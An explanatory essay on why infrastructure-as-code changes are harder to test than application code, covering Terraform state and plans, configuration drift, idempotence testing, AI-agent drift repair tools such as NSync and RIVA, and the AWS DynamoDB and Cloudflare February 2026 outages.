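# Why infrastructure changes are harder to test before deployment than application code

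## What infrastructure code is and what a test of it would have to show

Infrastructure as code is the practice of describing computing resources (servers, networks, databases, access permissions) in text files, which a tool reads to create, change or delete those resources. It replaces typing commands into machines one at a time or clicking through a web console. Because the description is text, a team can keep its history, review a change before it takes effect, and build a second copy of a system from the same files. The idea goes back at least to CFEngine, which Mark Burgess created in 1993. The practice spread with cloud computing, where a customer rents resources from a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google and manages them through the provider's programming interface (API). Terraform, which HashiCorp released in 2014, is a widely used tool.

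Infrastructure files are harder to test than their resemblance to other code leads programmers to expect. Running one changes a live system that several people share and the provider partly controls, and a trial run elsewhere leaves out much of that system. How much it leaves out matters to anyone who approves such changes and, lately, to anyone who lets an AI agent make them.

### Three states and two steps

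Most infrastructure files are declarative, which means they describe the result and leave the steps to the tool. For example, the code for a small online ticket shop declares three resources. The first is a private network called `shop-net`. The second is a database called `orders-db`, which is "managed", meaning the provider runs the database software. The third is a storage bucket, or container for files, called `receipts`, which holds the receipts that customers download.

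This code describes the desired state, while the real state is what exists at the provider. The tool also keeps a recorded state, which is its record of what exists. According to HashiCorp's *State*, a page of the Terraform documentation, the main purpose of this record is to bind each resource in the code to one object in the remote system. For example, if the code contains the name `orders-db` and the provider has a database with a long identifier, the record links the two. By default, the record is a single file on the disk of whoever ran the tool, and the team loses these links if it loses the file.

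Work then goes in two steps. The plan is the tool's computed list of intended changes, and apply is the step that carries them out. What ends up in the plan depends on all three states, as the `receipts` bucket shows:

| In the code | In the record | At the provider | What the plan proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | create the bucket |
| yes | yes | yes, with other settings | change the settings |
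| yes | yes | no, someone deleted it by hand | create it again |
| no | yes | yes | destroy it |
| yes | no | yes, someone made it by hand | create it, though the name may already be in use |

The fourth row surprises newcomers. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that Terraform will plan to destroy a resource that has gone from the code but still has an entry in the record. A developer who deletes the code for a bucket has therefore requested the deletion of the bucket itself, intentionally or not. In the last row, the plan looks sensible, but the apply may well fail.

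A plan is the nearest thing infrastructure has to a dry run. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes three operations: Terraform reads the current state of the objects that already exist, compares the code with the prior state, and proposes actions that should make the objects match the code. It doesn't carry out those actions. Terraform contacts the provider only to read, so a plan can't show whether the provider would refuse a request, how long the change would take, or how the new network would handle traffic. The provider assigns `orders-db` its address on creating it, so a first plan has placeholders for that address and everything computed from it. Coppa, Sokolowski and Salvaneschi (2025) identify behaviour that depends on the states of resources as a particular difficulty in testing infrastructure programs. HashiCorp also warns that other changes made to the system after planning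 can alter the final effect, and advises users to check the final plan again before they apply it.

### What an application test holds fixed

The ticket shop also has application code, such as a function that computes the price of an order. A unit test, a small test of one piece of code, builds an order for two tickets at 20 euros each, applies a 10 per cent discount and checks that the result is 36 euros.

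Beck, in *Desirable Unit Tests*, lists the properties that make such tests useful, among them that they are isolated from each other, deterministic and fast. Isolation depends mostly on the starting point. A test that creates all its input data from scratch gives the same result in whatever order the tests run. Beck, in *Composable Tests*, likens this to referential transparency, the property of a function whose result depends only on its arguments. Nothing is left to clean up after the test, since the order for two tickets disappears with the program's memory. Speed matters because developers can run fast tests frequently and get immediate feedback, according to Google's guidance on unit tests. The other properties are worth little without determinism. Fowler, in *Eradicating Non-Determinism in Tests*, describes teams whose tests had become so unreliable that people hardly looked at whether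 they passed.

Even under these conditions, a passing test supports only a modest claim. Beck thinks passing unit tests probably give little confidence in the whole system, while failing ones give great confidence that something is broken. It is therefore fair to expect an infrastructure test's result to hold in production, the live system, but not to expect the test to prove that the system works. The price function's test result holds in production because the function performs the same arithmetic there as it does in the test.

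The contrast fits in two lines. An application test observes, in a fixed environment,

> f(code, input)

whereas applying an infrastructure change yields

> f(code, recorded state, real state, provider behaviour, quotas, time)

Quotas are the provider's limits on how much of a resource an account may use or how often it may call the API. Time means both when the change runs and the order in which its parallel operations happen to finish.

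A test outside production uses the same code but different values for most of the other arguments. It may start with a fresh record and an empty account, or run in staging, a smaller copy of the production system. It may use an emulator, a local program that answers API calls in the provider's place. If *x* stands for production's values of these other arguments and *x′* for the test's, the team wants to know f(code, *x*) but has observed f(code, *x′*). The observation is informative only if f hardly depends on the difference between *x* and *x′*.

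That condition can hold for one property of a change and fail for another. If `receipts` refuses public access in a test account, it will probably do the same in the real one. But if the test database is empty and the real one holds four years of orders, a change to `orders-db` that finishes within ten minutes in the test probably won't finish that quickly in the real account.

Unlike the price function, which returns a number and leaves its arguments unchanged, apply overwrites two of its arguments, the real state and the record. A team that has run a change once in production therefore cannot run it again from the same starting point.

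The best numbers on how strongly f depends on the real state come from *When Your Infrastructure Is a Buggy Program* (Drosos, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2024), a study of 360 bugs in the ecosystems of Ansible, Puppet and Chef, three tools that mostly configure software on servers. *Evaluating Infrastructure as Code Testing Practices in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Hamzabegovic, 2026), a Vienna master's thesis, reports from that study that more than half of the bugs appeared only under specific initial conditions. Among bugs in the reusable modules, 65 per cent needed some pre-existing state, and in most of those cases the module under test did not manage that state. Reported bugs are not a random sample of failures, and Terraform is a different sort of tool, so the percentages may not apply more widely. The dependence itself is hard to dismiss, though, because even a carefully written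 test would have missed the bugs that needed pre-existing state if it started from a clean machine.

Many test suites start from a clean environment. Hamzabegovic examined 25 open-source projects selected for having infrastructure tests and found that 12 of them meaningfully tested changes to existing infrastructure, including 4 of the 13 in the Terraform ecosystem. No project systematically tested what happens when a quota runs out or the provider denies a permission. Most of these suites vary the code in the formula and leave the other arguments at convenient values.

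### Why tests of declarations add little, and why Morris writes them anyway

In *Infrastructure as Code*, the engineer Kief Morris (2020) gives the example of code that declares a subnet, a section of a network, with the name `private_A` and the address range 192.168.0.0/16. The obvious test asserts that a subnet with that name and range exists, which restates the code. Whenever the code changes, somebody changes the test to match, and Morris calls a suite of such tests a bookkeeping exercise.

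He then identifies three risks the test could uncover. The first is that nobody ever applied the code, but a single test can reveal that for many declarations at once. The second is that the tool applied the code wrongly and returned no error. That would be a bug in the tool, which its developers should fix, or the team should switch tools. The third is that someone changed the code and forgot to update the test, a risk the team could remove by deleting the test.

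Morris dismisses bugs in the tool a little too quickly. Before it changes anything, an infrastructure tool has to query the existing state and compare it with the desired one, and *State Reconciliation Defects in Infrastructure as Code* (2024) categorises 5,110 defects related to that step alone. A raw count doesn't give a failure rate, and testing every declaration would be a poor way to find such defects, so his advice still holds. But his list also omits the risk that the tool may apply a declaration correctly when the declaration itself is wrong for its surroundings. For example, if `private_A` and the network that contains it both have the range 192.168.0.0/16, the subnet takes all 65,536 addresses, leaving none for a second subnet. A test that restates the declaration still passes, because it compares the result with the line that produced it.

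According to Morris, tests are useful where the outcome can vary or where several declarations combine. His example of the first is a subnet whose range comes from two function calls, either of which might fail or interact badly with the other. His example of the second is a combination of an address block, a load balancer, routing rules and a gateway. Each is too simple to deserve its own test, but it is well worth testing whether someone can connect from point A to point B. For the ticket shop, that would mean checking that the shop's server can reach `orders-db` and that a stranger on the internet can't. Atlassian's Kubernetes team, which runs a platform for software containers, similarly checks that a container can look up internal and external names, that its logs arrive at the logging portal, and that the network blocks its traffic to certain resources.

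Morris argues that infrastructure is worth testing because teams keep changing it after the first build. A live system needs patches, upgrades and fixes, and there are far more of these changes than people expect. He wants every change tested, but with a different mix of tests than applications use. The usual advice for applications is a pyramid, with many small tests at the bottom and a few broad ones at the top. For declarative infrastructure, he expects something more like a diamond, with fewer small tests at the bottom, because there is little to test usefully without the infrastructure itself.

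The projects in Hamzabegovic's sample broadly support Morris's view. One Terraform project for Google Cloud networks has 16 submodules and no unit tests, relying instead on 17 test scenarios that create real resources. Another, `terraform-null-label`, only assembles names and tags out of strings, and it has thorough tests that check its output. The tests that Morris values most are much rarer. All 25 projects check the tool's own report of what it did, but only nine independently query a provider or another outside service, and only four test how an application behaves on the finished infrastructure, for example by sending it web requests. Such tests are probably rare because, as Morris notes, creating infrastructure to test on takes so long.

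Researchers have tried to make the tests at the bottom of the diamond take less effort. *Automated Infrastructure as Code Program Testing* (2024) presents ProTI, a tool for infrastructure programs written in the general-purpose language TypeScript. ProTI automatically replaces every resource with a stand-in, then runs the program in many configurations. It was evaluated on 6,081 programs from GitHub and on artificial benchmarks. This method thoroughly explores the first argument of f and finds real bugs in programs with loops and branches. Because the stand-ins replace the real state and the provider, the tests can show only the state and provider behavior that someone built into the stand-ins.

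Morris also argued on the book's website in July 2026 that people can give an AI agent a wider remit when the outcome is easy to check reliably, but must give it a narrower one when checking is difficult or a mistake would be serious.

### Application code has state too

An experienced programmer will object that none of this is unique to infrastructure. Suppose the ticket shop's developers write a database migration, a script that changes the structure of stored data, to require a phone number for every order. Their test database contains ten orders, all with phone numbers, and the script succeeds. In production it fails because thousands of old orders have no phone number. Similarly, some programs that run across several machines fail only if the link between two machines drops during one particular write. In these examples the outcome depends on real state and on time, and the formula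 applies unchanged. On this view, infrastructure code is ordinary software that depends heavily on state, and the difference is one of degree.

The bucket example suggests that testing an infrastructure change differs in kind from testing a database migration. Some providers require bucket names to be unique across all their customers, so no test can create a bucket with the shop's name while the shop's bucket exists. The test has to use another name, and whatever depends on the real one goes untested. To test the migration, engineers can restore last night's backup on a spare machine with the same version of the database software, run the script and throw the copy away. This sets nearly every argument to its production value. They can't do the same for the infrastructure change, because the provider runs one live system and doesn't give out copies of it. The names and quotas also belong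 to the account where the change will happen, so the deployment is the only run with all of production's values.

The difference is still better described as one of degree, though it is large. An application that charges credit cards calls a payment company's API, and its developers can't copy the payment company any more than the shop can copy Amazon. The two cases differ in how much remains to test without the outside party. The application's developers can put the payment call behind a narrow interface, use a fake in their tests, and still have prices, discounts and refund rules to check. Without the provider, the declaration of `shop-net` is just a name and an address range, and a test of those would again only restate the declaration. Where infrastructure code does contain a real computation, as `terraform-null-label` does, ordinary testing methods work on it.

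## Shared state that keeps changing, and drift

The real state of the ticket shop can change even when nobody touches its code. Suppose an engineer enlarges `orders-db` in the provider's web console. The code still specifies the smaller database, so it no longer matches the real one. This is drift, a difference between the real state and the state that the code or the tool's record describes.

Drift differs from a bug in the code. If a developer gives `shop-net` the wrong address range and the tool applies it, the code, the record and the provider all have the same wrong range. Drift also differs from a stale record, which is a much smaller problem. If the engineer also puts the new database size into the code, only the record is out of date. During the next plan, Terraform will read the database, find that its size matches the code and propose no change. If the code still has the old size,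 Terraform will read the new one and propose shrinking the database back.

*RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition of drift. It counts bugs in the code as a cause, as well as resources that come up incomplete although the provider returned no error. A server that starts without its firewall rules also fits the narrower definition, because it differs from its code from the beginning.

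### Where drift comes from

People who cause drift often have a good reason. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan et al., 2025) reports several from interviews with a major cloud provider. During an outage, engineers bypass the code because direct commands are faster. When they tune performance, they would rather try settings in a dashboard than write and deploy code for every trial. When they debug a live system, they switch on extra logging or build a temporary dashboard. Drift arises when nobody copies the resulting changes back into the code.

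Drift can also occur when every team makes changes only through its own code. CloudFormation, Amazon's infrastructure tool, groups resources into units called stacks. A security team can attach an access policy from its stack to a role (a set of permissions) in the shop's stack. AWS's documentation page *Using drift-aware change sets* warns that CloudFormation can treat such an attachment as drift and revert it. Splitting the code between teams doesn't prevent this. In *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that an infrastructure tool tracks only the state within its own workflow, while all workflows share the underlying resources and the account's quotas.

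The provider makes changes too. A customer can let AWS install minor database upgrades automatically or add and remove servers as traffic varies. AWS notes that these changes can show up as drift.

There is little good data on how common drift is. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, cites a 2024 report by Firefly in which two-thirds of organisations had measurable drift every week. Firefly sells a tool for tracking drift, so the figure is a rough indication at best.

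### One line of code, two outcomes

Suppose the shop's code gives `orders-db` 4 GB of memory. When tickets for a famous band go on sale, the database runs low on memory, and an engineer raises it to 16 GB in the console. A week later, a developer who doesn't know about this changes the 4 in the code to 8 to leave some room for growth. The change passes every test in staging, which still has 4 GB, but in production it cuts the memory from 16 GB to 8, and the next big sale may take the shop down.

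AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets* describes an engineer who raises a function's memory from 128 MB to 512 MB by hand, after which a new template sets it to 256 MB. Whether a reviewer notices the reduction before deployment depends on what the preview compares. A Terraform plan would show a drop from 512 MB to 256 MB, because Terraform reads the function's current setting first. CloudFormation's standard change set would show an increase from 128 MB to 256 MB, because it compares the new template only with the last one deployed. In November 2025, AWS introduced drift-aware change sets, which add the actual state to the comparison (AWS, 2025). They also make a failed deployment safer, because CloudFormation then restores resources to their state just before the deployment, whereas returning to the old template could wipe out an emergency fix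 made by hand.

In another of AWS's examples, overwriting the drift is right. A developer opens a port for remote login while debugging and forgets to close it. The template hasn't changed, so a standard change set is empty and the port stays open. A drift-aware change set lists the rule for removal. It would also list the extra database memory for removal, so somebody has to know which of the two edits the shop still needs.

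Traugott and Brown (2002), in *Why Order Matters*, describe a colleague who wanted to clear out a directory. The development group's source code was normally attached over the network on top of that directory, so he planned to detach it, delete what was underneath and attach it again. The detach command failed because the directory was in use. His pager went off while he was sorting that out, and when he came back he carried on with the deletion. The command would have removed only some leftovers if the source code had been detached, but because it was still attached, the command deleted the group's work, which had not been backed up for quite some time.

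### Convergence and congruence

System administrators were arguing about how to deal with drift well before most of them used cloud providers. One camp favoured convergence, meaning rules that move a machine towards a target state whatever its current state. For example, a rule may install a package only if it is missing. *The Maelstrom* (Couch and Daniels, 2001) applied the idea to network repair, with scripts that change a setting only if it breaks an accepted norm. CFEngine also works by convergence.

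Traugott and Brown argued for congruence, in which every machine of a kind starts from the same disk image and then receives the same changes in the same order. Their tool, ISconf, keeps a journal of all changes and can replay it on a new machine. In the formula f(code, recorded state, real state, …), convergence is meant to make f independent of the real state. Congruence does not reduce this dependence, but is meant to make the real state the same in test and production.

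The argument for order starts with the files a convergent tool doesn't manage. The tool typically manages a few hundred files on a machine, and all the others can differ from one machine to the next. Nobody can tell which differences are harmless, because any of them might matter to a future change and nobody knows what all those changes will be. Traugott and Brown add that a test validates a change only under the conditions of that test. Success on one machine is therefore good evidence about another only if the two have the same history. If their histories differ, the team has to test on every production machine, either taking each one out of service or trying untested code on users.

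The tool also runs on the machine that it changes, so a change can break the tool. When CFEngine is upgraded from version 1 to version 2, for example, the new configuration files contain instructions that only the new program understands. If a new file reaches a machine before the new program does, the old program fails on it and can't install the new one. Traugott and Brown cite work by Jeffrey D'Amelia and John Hart, who found that installation order can also matter for Red Hat packages that declare no dependency on each other.

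From this they predict that the cheapest way to keep two machines behaving identically is always to make the same changes to both in the same order. Their evidence for "cheapest" is thin, consisting of their own experience and a calculated cost curve for a company with 300 machines. They also claim that a team can test a change on one congruent machine and then deploy it "without risk of failure". That can't be right, because they define congruence by the contents of the disk, excluding user data and logs, and two machines with identical system files can still receive very different data and traffic. But the point about testing depends on neither claim, and it is hard to rebut for machines with different histories.

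Mark Burgess, who created CFEngine, thought the approach fragile. In his conference slides, *3 Myths and 3 Challenges*, he lists "ordered sequential control" among the myths of the trade and objects that it depends on the starting state instead of the end state. A single manual edit breaks it, because replaying the journal no longer produces the machine that actually exists. Traugott and Brown concede that convergent tools are better at healing themselves. They treat an unexplained difference like a security breach, which means finding the cause and rebuilding the machine.

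Rebuilding works well for a server that holds nothing of value, and the idea has lasted. Some 15 years after the 2002 paper, Kauhaus called it a career-changing moment in *Thoughts on systems management methods*, a post that also explains his company's move to NixOS, a version of Linux that builds the whole system from a description. Rebuilding works much less well for the ticket shop. Nobody can recreate four years of orders by replaying a journal, and no journal at the shop includes the provider's upgrades or the security team's policies. Terraform uses convergence, which means it starts from whatever it finds and computes the difference. For a shared cloud account, there is hardly any alternative.

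### Running a script twice

A convergent tool must be able to run again without doing damage. This property is called idempotence, which means that applying the same change twice has the same result as applying it once. For a task *a*, this can be written as *a* ∘ *a* ≈ *a*, where ∘ means "followed by".

*Testing Idempotence for Infrastructure as Code* (Hummer, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2013) tests idempotence in Chef, a tool that configures servers with packages of scripts called cookbooks. Teams run the cookbooks periodically to undo manual changes. The paper defines idempotence in a way that a program can check. Once a task has succeeded, every later run must also succeed, and must either change nothing or end in a state that doesn't conflict with the previous one. For example, a database server may go from "booting" to "started" but not from "booting" to "stopped".

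Their framework built a model of each cookbook's tasks and generated test cases from it. In a typical case, it ran the first few tasks, stopped as if interrupted, and started again from the first task. Each case ran in its own clean container, a lightweight isolated machine. Before and after each task, the framework recorded the system's state, including open ports, running services, file contents and permissions, users, and installed packages.

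The team ran 3,671 test cases this way on 298 versions of 161 cookbooks. Nearly a third of the versions (92) had at least one task that was not idempotent. Of the 263 non-idempotent tasks, 90 were free-form scripts, which the cookbook author has to make idempotent. Chef's ready-made building blocks could also fail when an author combined them badly.

One bug in the cookbook for the web server Tomcat appears only when a run is interrupted at one of two points. Task 16 copies configuration files as the user `tomcat`, unless a certain marker file exists. Task 21 rewrites one of those files as the administrator, who then owns it. Task 23 creates the marker file. If a run is interrupted after task 21 or 22, the next run reaches task 16, finds no marker file and tries to overwrite the administrator's file as `tomcat`, which the operating system blocks. Of the 23 test cases for this cookbook, only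 the two that stopped at those points failed.

The one-third share doesn't generalize to all infrastructure code, because Hummer and colleagues chose popular cookbooks with a mix of scripts and ready-made blocks, and the results are from Chef as it was in 2013. Newer versions of popular cookbooks had as many faults as the older ones or fewer. A more important limitation here is that every test began in a clean container, so the starting states were mostly ones the cookbook itself had produced. A machine that several people have edited for years is a harder case, and Drosos and colleagues found that many bugs depend on state that the module under test doesn't manage.

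### When the check is out of date

Idempotence doesn't help if the state changes after a tool reads it but before the tool acts. For a drift-aware change set, CloudFormation reads the actual state when someone creates the change set. If an engineer enlarges the database after that and a colleague then approves the change set, the comparison the colleague approves still shows the database's old size.

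In October 2025 a check of this sort went out of date inside AWS itself, in a matter of moments and with no human involved. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence. DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. A component called the Planner regularly drew up a new plan, which listed the load balancers (machines that distribute traffic) for each DynamoDB name. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, worked independently in three separate zones. Each looked for new plans and wrote them into the directory, one name after another. Then, late on 19 October:

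1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan already in place. It was, so the Enactor started work.
2. The Enactor ran into unusually long delays and had to retry several names. Meanwhile the Planner went on producing newer plans.
3. Another Enactor picked up one of these newer plans and quickly applied it to every name. It then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
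4. At the same time the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one. With it went every address for that name.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. The failure began at 11.48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced it to DNS by 12.38 a.m. and restored the records by 2.25 a.m., but launches of new virtual servers did not fully return to normal until 1.50 p.m.

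The designers planned for simultaneous updates by making each write a transaction, an all-or-nothing operation, so two Enactors could not leave a name with a mixture of two plans. But the age check was outside the transaction. Including it in each write would have kept the old plan out. No test with a single Enactor could have exposed the fault, and a test with all three would have exposed it only if one stalled for long enough and the clean-up started at the wrong moment. AWS switched off both components worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans.

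This was the provider's internal automation, but customers' Terraform changes are also planned, checked and then applied after a delay, often a much longer one.

A fresh check can still miss an operation already under way. Li and colleagues ran six operations on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, from three separate sessions. Two of the sessions added different subnets to the same network at the same time. Azure accepted one request and rejected the other because it was still working on the network. Either request would have succeeded alone. Running all six operations one at a time avoided the conflict but took 33 seconds instead of 18. Their prototype coordinator, CloudWeaver, held back only the conflicting request and finished all six in under 26 seconds. They designed it for AI agents, which can otherwise undo each other's work on the same machine.

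### Finding and repairing drift

Terraform is good at detecting changes to resources that it already manages. Bhagvanthakur made 62 changes in a test account with 847 resources, and `terraform plan` revealed all of them. The difficulty was picking out the ones that mattered, since 34 were routine changes in the number of servers and 9 concerned labels and the like. A filter that rates changes by severity cut the list to 17, but it dropped one of the eight security changes, an altered software runtime that it had rated as medium. (Seven out of eight is 88 per cent, not the 94 per cent that the paper gives.)

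Terraform can't detect a new resource that someone created by hand, because the resource isn't in its record. Some commercial tools therefore scan the whole account at intervals. According to Yang and colleagues, scanning requires constant API calls across every region, may hit the provider's rate limits, and finds drift late.

Their system, NSync, starts from the provider's audit log, which records the API calls made through console clicks, typed commands and Terraform runs. NSync discards read-only calls. A language model then labels each remaining call as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching a resource, and rules remove changes that didn't last, such as the creation of a server that was later deleted. An AI agent uses the resulting list to edit the code until it matches the real state. The agent can't test its edits by applying them, since that would change live infrastructure,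 so it relies on read-only tools. The most important one gives it a shortened report of the remaining differences.

Yang and colleagues tested NSync on 372 drift scenarios in five public Terraform projects, which ranged from 47 to 1,930 resources. They took most scenarios from AWS's instructions for common maintenance jobs, made each change on real AWS infrastructure from a separate workspace, and gave NSync the log and the outdated code. They counted a repair as correct if Terraform then had no changes to make except linking existing resources to the new code. NSync produced at least one correct repair in three attempts in 97 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 71 per cent for an agent that used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but had only general file and command tools. The average success rates for a single attempt were 80 and 49 per cent.

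The single-attempt figure is more useful for a team that has no answer key for choosing among three repairs. It would probably be higher today, as models have improved a great deal since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A Terraform plan treats the code as correct and proposes to reverse whatever has drifted. The simpler agent sometimes accepted this and concluded that it should apply the old code, which would have undone the change it was supposed to preserve. Without the shortened report, NSync's score on one of the projects fell from 98 to 60 per cent.

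Abuzakuk and colleagues worry about a different failure, in which the agent's tools return wrong answers without reporting an error. An empty log, for example, may mean that nothing happened or that the log reader is broken. Their system, RIVA, has one agent that judges whether the infrastructure meets its specification and another that devises checks. The judging agent can't reach a conclusion about a property until it has the results of a set number of different checks, normally two, on the assumption that two unrelated tools are unlikely to fail in the same way.

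RIVA was tested with the model gpt-oss:120b on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark in which agents have to detect, locate and explain faults in a small cloud system. With working tools, RIVA solved 43.8 per cent of the tasks and a standard single agent solved 28 per cent. When one tool returned empty results, RIVA averaged 50 per cent and the single agent 27.3 per cent.

RIVA thus did better with a broken tool than with working ones, and the broken tool barely hurt the single agent's results. The results are therefore decent evidence that two agents diagnose faults better than one, but weak evidence that cross-checking protects against bad readings. When the researchers required three different checks, the score fell to zero, because the benchmark didn't offer three ways to check the same thing and the agents looped until they ran out of steps. Abuzakuk and colleagues call AIOpsLab too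 restrictive and want a benchmark closer to real infrastructure code. So far, the scores provide little evidence of how well RIVA finds drift.

Some drift escapes all these methods. CloudFormation can't read back passwords and other secrets, so it compares the new template with the values from the last deployment and misses a password that someone changed by hand. AWS also lists 27 resource types, including a database proxy and several kinds of access policy, for which even a drift-aware change set falls back on the old template. If a port was open for an hour and then closed, a later comparison can't detect the change, although someone may have used the port.

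The largest gap is that the audit log doesn't record why an engineer made a change. NSync is built on the assumption that every difference should go into the code, and Yang and colleagues leave it to future work to determine which changes to keep and which to reverse. NSync would write the shop's 16 GB of memory into the code, but it would also write in the forgotten remote-login port, which the next reviewer would think was intentional. The log shows both as edits by an engineer with permission to make them. AWS advises teams to document emergency changes, which works if the engineer remembers to do it after the outage.

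## Why a pass in staging may not hold in production

Before a team applies a change to production, it usually tries the change in staging, which serves no real customers. The ticket shop's staging account, for example, has its own network, a small database of invented orders and an almost empty bucket, all built from the production code with different parameters. If the apply succeeds there and the tests pass, the team draws an inference:

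1. The change worked in staging.
2. Staging resembles production in every respect that matters to this change.
3. So the change will work in production.

A successful staging run is evidence that the change worked in staging, but not that staging resembles production, which the team has to establish in some other way or assume. *Chaos Engineering* (2024), a review of the literature on deliberately causing failures to see how systems cope, says that staging closely mirrors production but may miss the complexity of real operations. It therefore treats staging tests as a complement to tests in production.

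### An assumption that is hard to check

Staging and production need to match in different ways for different changes. To check that they match, a team would have to work out what each change depends on and then compare the two environments on those points.

There is little research on how many teams do this. Nazário, Bonifácio and Pinto (2025) interviewed 17 practitioners from different companies for *Mitigating Configuration Differences Between Development and Production Environments*. Six managed the differences by hand, one with a checklist and another because, he said, his team didn't know how to automate the work. Only five thought their company's measures were sufficient. Most of the eight strategies in the paper's catalogue are ways of setting configuration, and few interviewees described measuring how far two environments had diverged. One engineer uses the same Terraform code in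 every environment and changes only the parameters. This is good practice, but it makes only the desired states alike, and production can still drift from its desired state. The sample is small, and the researchers found many participants through acquaintances and social media, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

### Where the resemblance fails

In *Failures and Fixes*, Sillito and Kutomi (2020) analysed 30 incidents, half from interviews with engineers and half from published reports. They considered nearly all the incidents at least partly a failure of testing, and found three general ways test environments differ from production.

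Tests in staging can miss problems that depend on scale, running time or error states. In one case, a change to a database's setup looked fine until the daily peak, when the database couldn't keep up. In another, new logging code wrote more than the old code did and eventually filled the disks, but only after running for longer than the tests had. In a third, some services stayed broken after a network failure ended until somebody restarted them, and no test had put them through such a failure. The study can't show how common each problem is, because people tend to remember and publish serious incidents.

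Tiny slowdowns also become expensive at large scale. *ServiceLab* (Chow, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform Meta uses to test performance before release, looking for slowdowns as small as 0.01 per cent. Yet *FBDetect* (2024), which describes how Meta detects slowdowns in live systems, reports that some still get past the earlier tests.

A small staging system can be useful if it has the same structure as production. In one incident studied by Sillito and Kutomi, the test environment used a local cache, while production used a cache distributed over several machines, so the tests never ran the faulty code that decoded objects from the distributed cache. Two small machines sharing a cache would probably have exposed the fault.

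Permissions often differ between staging and production on purpose. Nine of the practitioners in the study by Nazário and colleagues mentioned access restrictions between environments, and one said that his team sometimes hands its software to the client's staff, who install it in a production system that the developers can't enter. Such restrictions improve security, but they also prevent the people who tested a change in staging from inspecting production. They can also make a change fail. If the shop's tool has administrator rights in staging but fewer permissions in production, an apply that succeeded in staging may stop halfway in production, leaving the new database without its access rules.

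The changes and errors that a production system has accumulated are hard to reproduce in staging because nobody has a full list of them. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, runs the network between its data centres as several parallel networks, or planes, which share the traffic. *MirrorNet* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for taking one plane out of service for an update by withdrawing its routes router by router. The procedure worked on three planes but caused traffic loss on the fourth, where an old configuration error had left one router without the forwarding method that the others used. The method it fell back on dropped traffic while the routes were changing. The first three planes were live production networks and resembled the fourth far more closely than a staging system would, but success on them still didn't show that the procedure would work on the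 fourth.

Most tests follow a user who clicks something and gets a response. A scheduled background job starts without a user and acts on whatever records it finds, so its effect depends heavily on the data. If it deletes the wrong records in staging, the error may go unnoticed because there are no customers to report it.

### Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026

Cloudflare runs a large network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes. Cloudflare announces these prefixes to other networks, which then send it the traffic for those addresses. If Cloudflare withdraws an announcement, the other networks lose their route and the customer's site becomes unreachable, even though its servers are working.

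Customers sometimes ask Cloudflare to remove a prefix, and its staff used to do this by hand. The company considered such manual work risky and wrote a cleanup job to replace it. The job would run regularly, fetch the list of prefixes awaiting deletion and delete them. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, published the relevant code. The job sent this query to Cloudflare's address database:

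`/v1/prefixes?pending_delete`

The flag `pending_delete` has no value here. The server's code checked whether the flag's value was a non-empty piece of text. With `pending_delete=true`, the server would have returned only the prefixes awaiting deletion. Because the value was empty, it returned every customer-owned prefix. The job treated the whole list as due for deletion and began deleting the prefixes and the records that depended on them.

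The engineer Lorin Hochstein at first thought this was a query with no filter, a mistake he has seen several times. In *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, Hochstein (2026) explains that the job did send the filter, but in a form the server didn't recognise. That makes the bug hard to spot in review, because the query contains the right word and the server's code works correctly for any client that supplies a value.

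The new release was fully in place at 17.46 UTC, and the job started ten minutes later. Engineers began investigating at 18.13, after one of Cloudflare's own websites failed, and one of them stopped the job at 18.46. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 prefixes, 25 per cent of the 4,306 that customers owned. The job processed the prefixes in turn and hadn't reached the rest. Cloudflare gives the total duration as 6 hours 7 minutes, although its timeline, which ends at 23.03, adds up to an hour less.

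Tuber and Trumic give two reasons why nobody caught the bug earlier. First, the staging data matched production as closely as possible, but not closely enough, and the mock data used to simulate the job's work was also inadequate. Second, the tests were incomplete. Engineers had successfully tested the steps a customer would follow to remove a prefix, but had not tested the case in which the job changed customers' data on its own.

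Even with better staging data, catching the fault would have required a test of the job. That test would have needed only two prefixes, one awaiting deletion and one in use, as long as it ran the job and then checked that the prefix in use was still there. If every prefix in the test data were awaiting deletion, the correct and faulty queries would return the same list and the test would pass. The outage is therefore at least as much an example of a missing test as of staging data that did not match production.

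Stopping the job didn't undo its work, and recovery took most of the incident because the damage was uneven. Cloudflare attaches its products to a prefix through records called service bindings, and the job had deleted some of these too. That left customers in three different states:

- Most had lost only the announcements. They could switch these back on in Cloudflare's dashboard.
- Some had also lost part of their bindings, so they could restore some prefixes but not others.
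- Others had lost all their bindings and could restore nothing themselves. Engineers had to send a configuration update to every machine at the edge of Cloudflare's network.

Cloudflare restored about 800 prefixes at around 20.20, but the last 300 or so took until 23.03. Laravel Cloud, a hosting service, was among the customers that couldn't fix the problem themselves. According to Laravel (2026), its team tried to follow Cloudflare's advice at about 19.40 and found its prefixes locked in a "Withdrawn" state. Its customers' applications kept running, but some were unreachable for about 3 hours 15 minutes.

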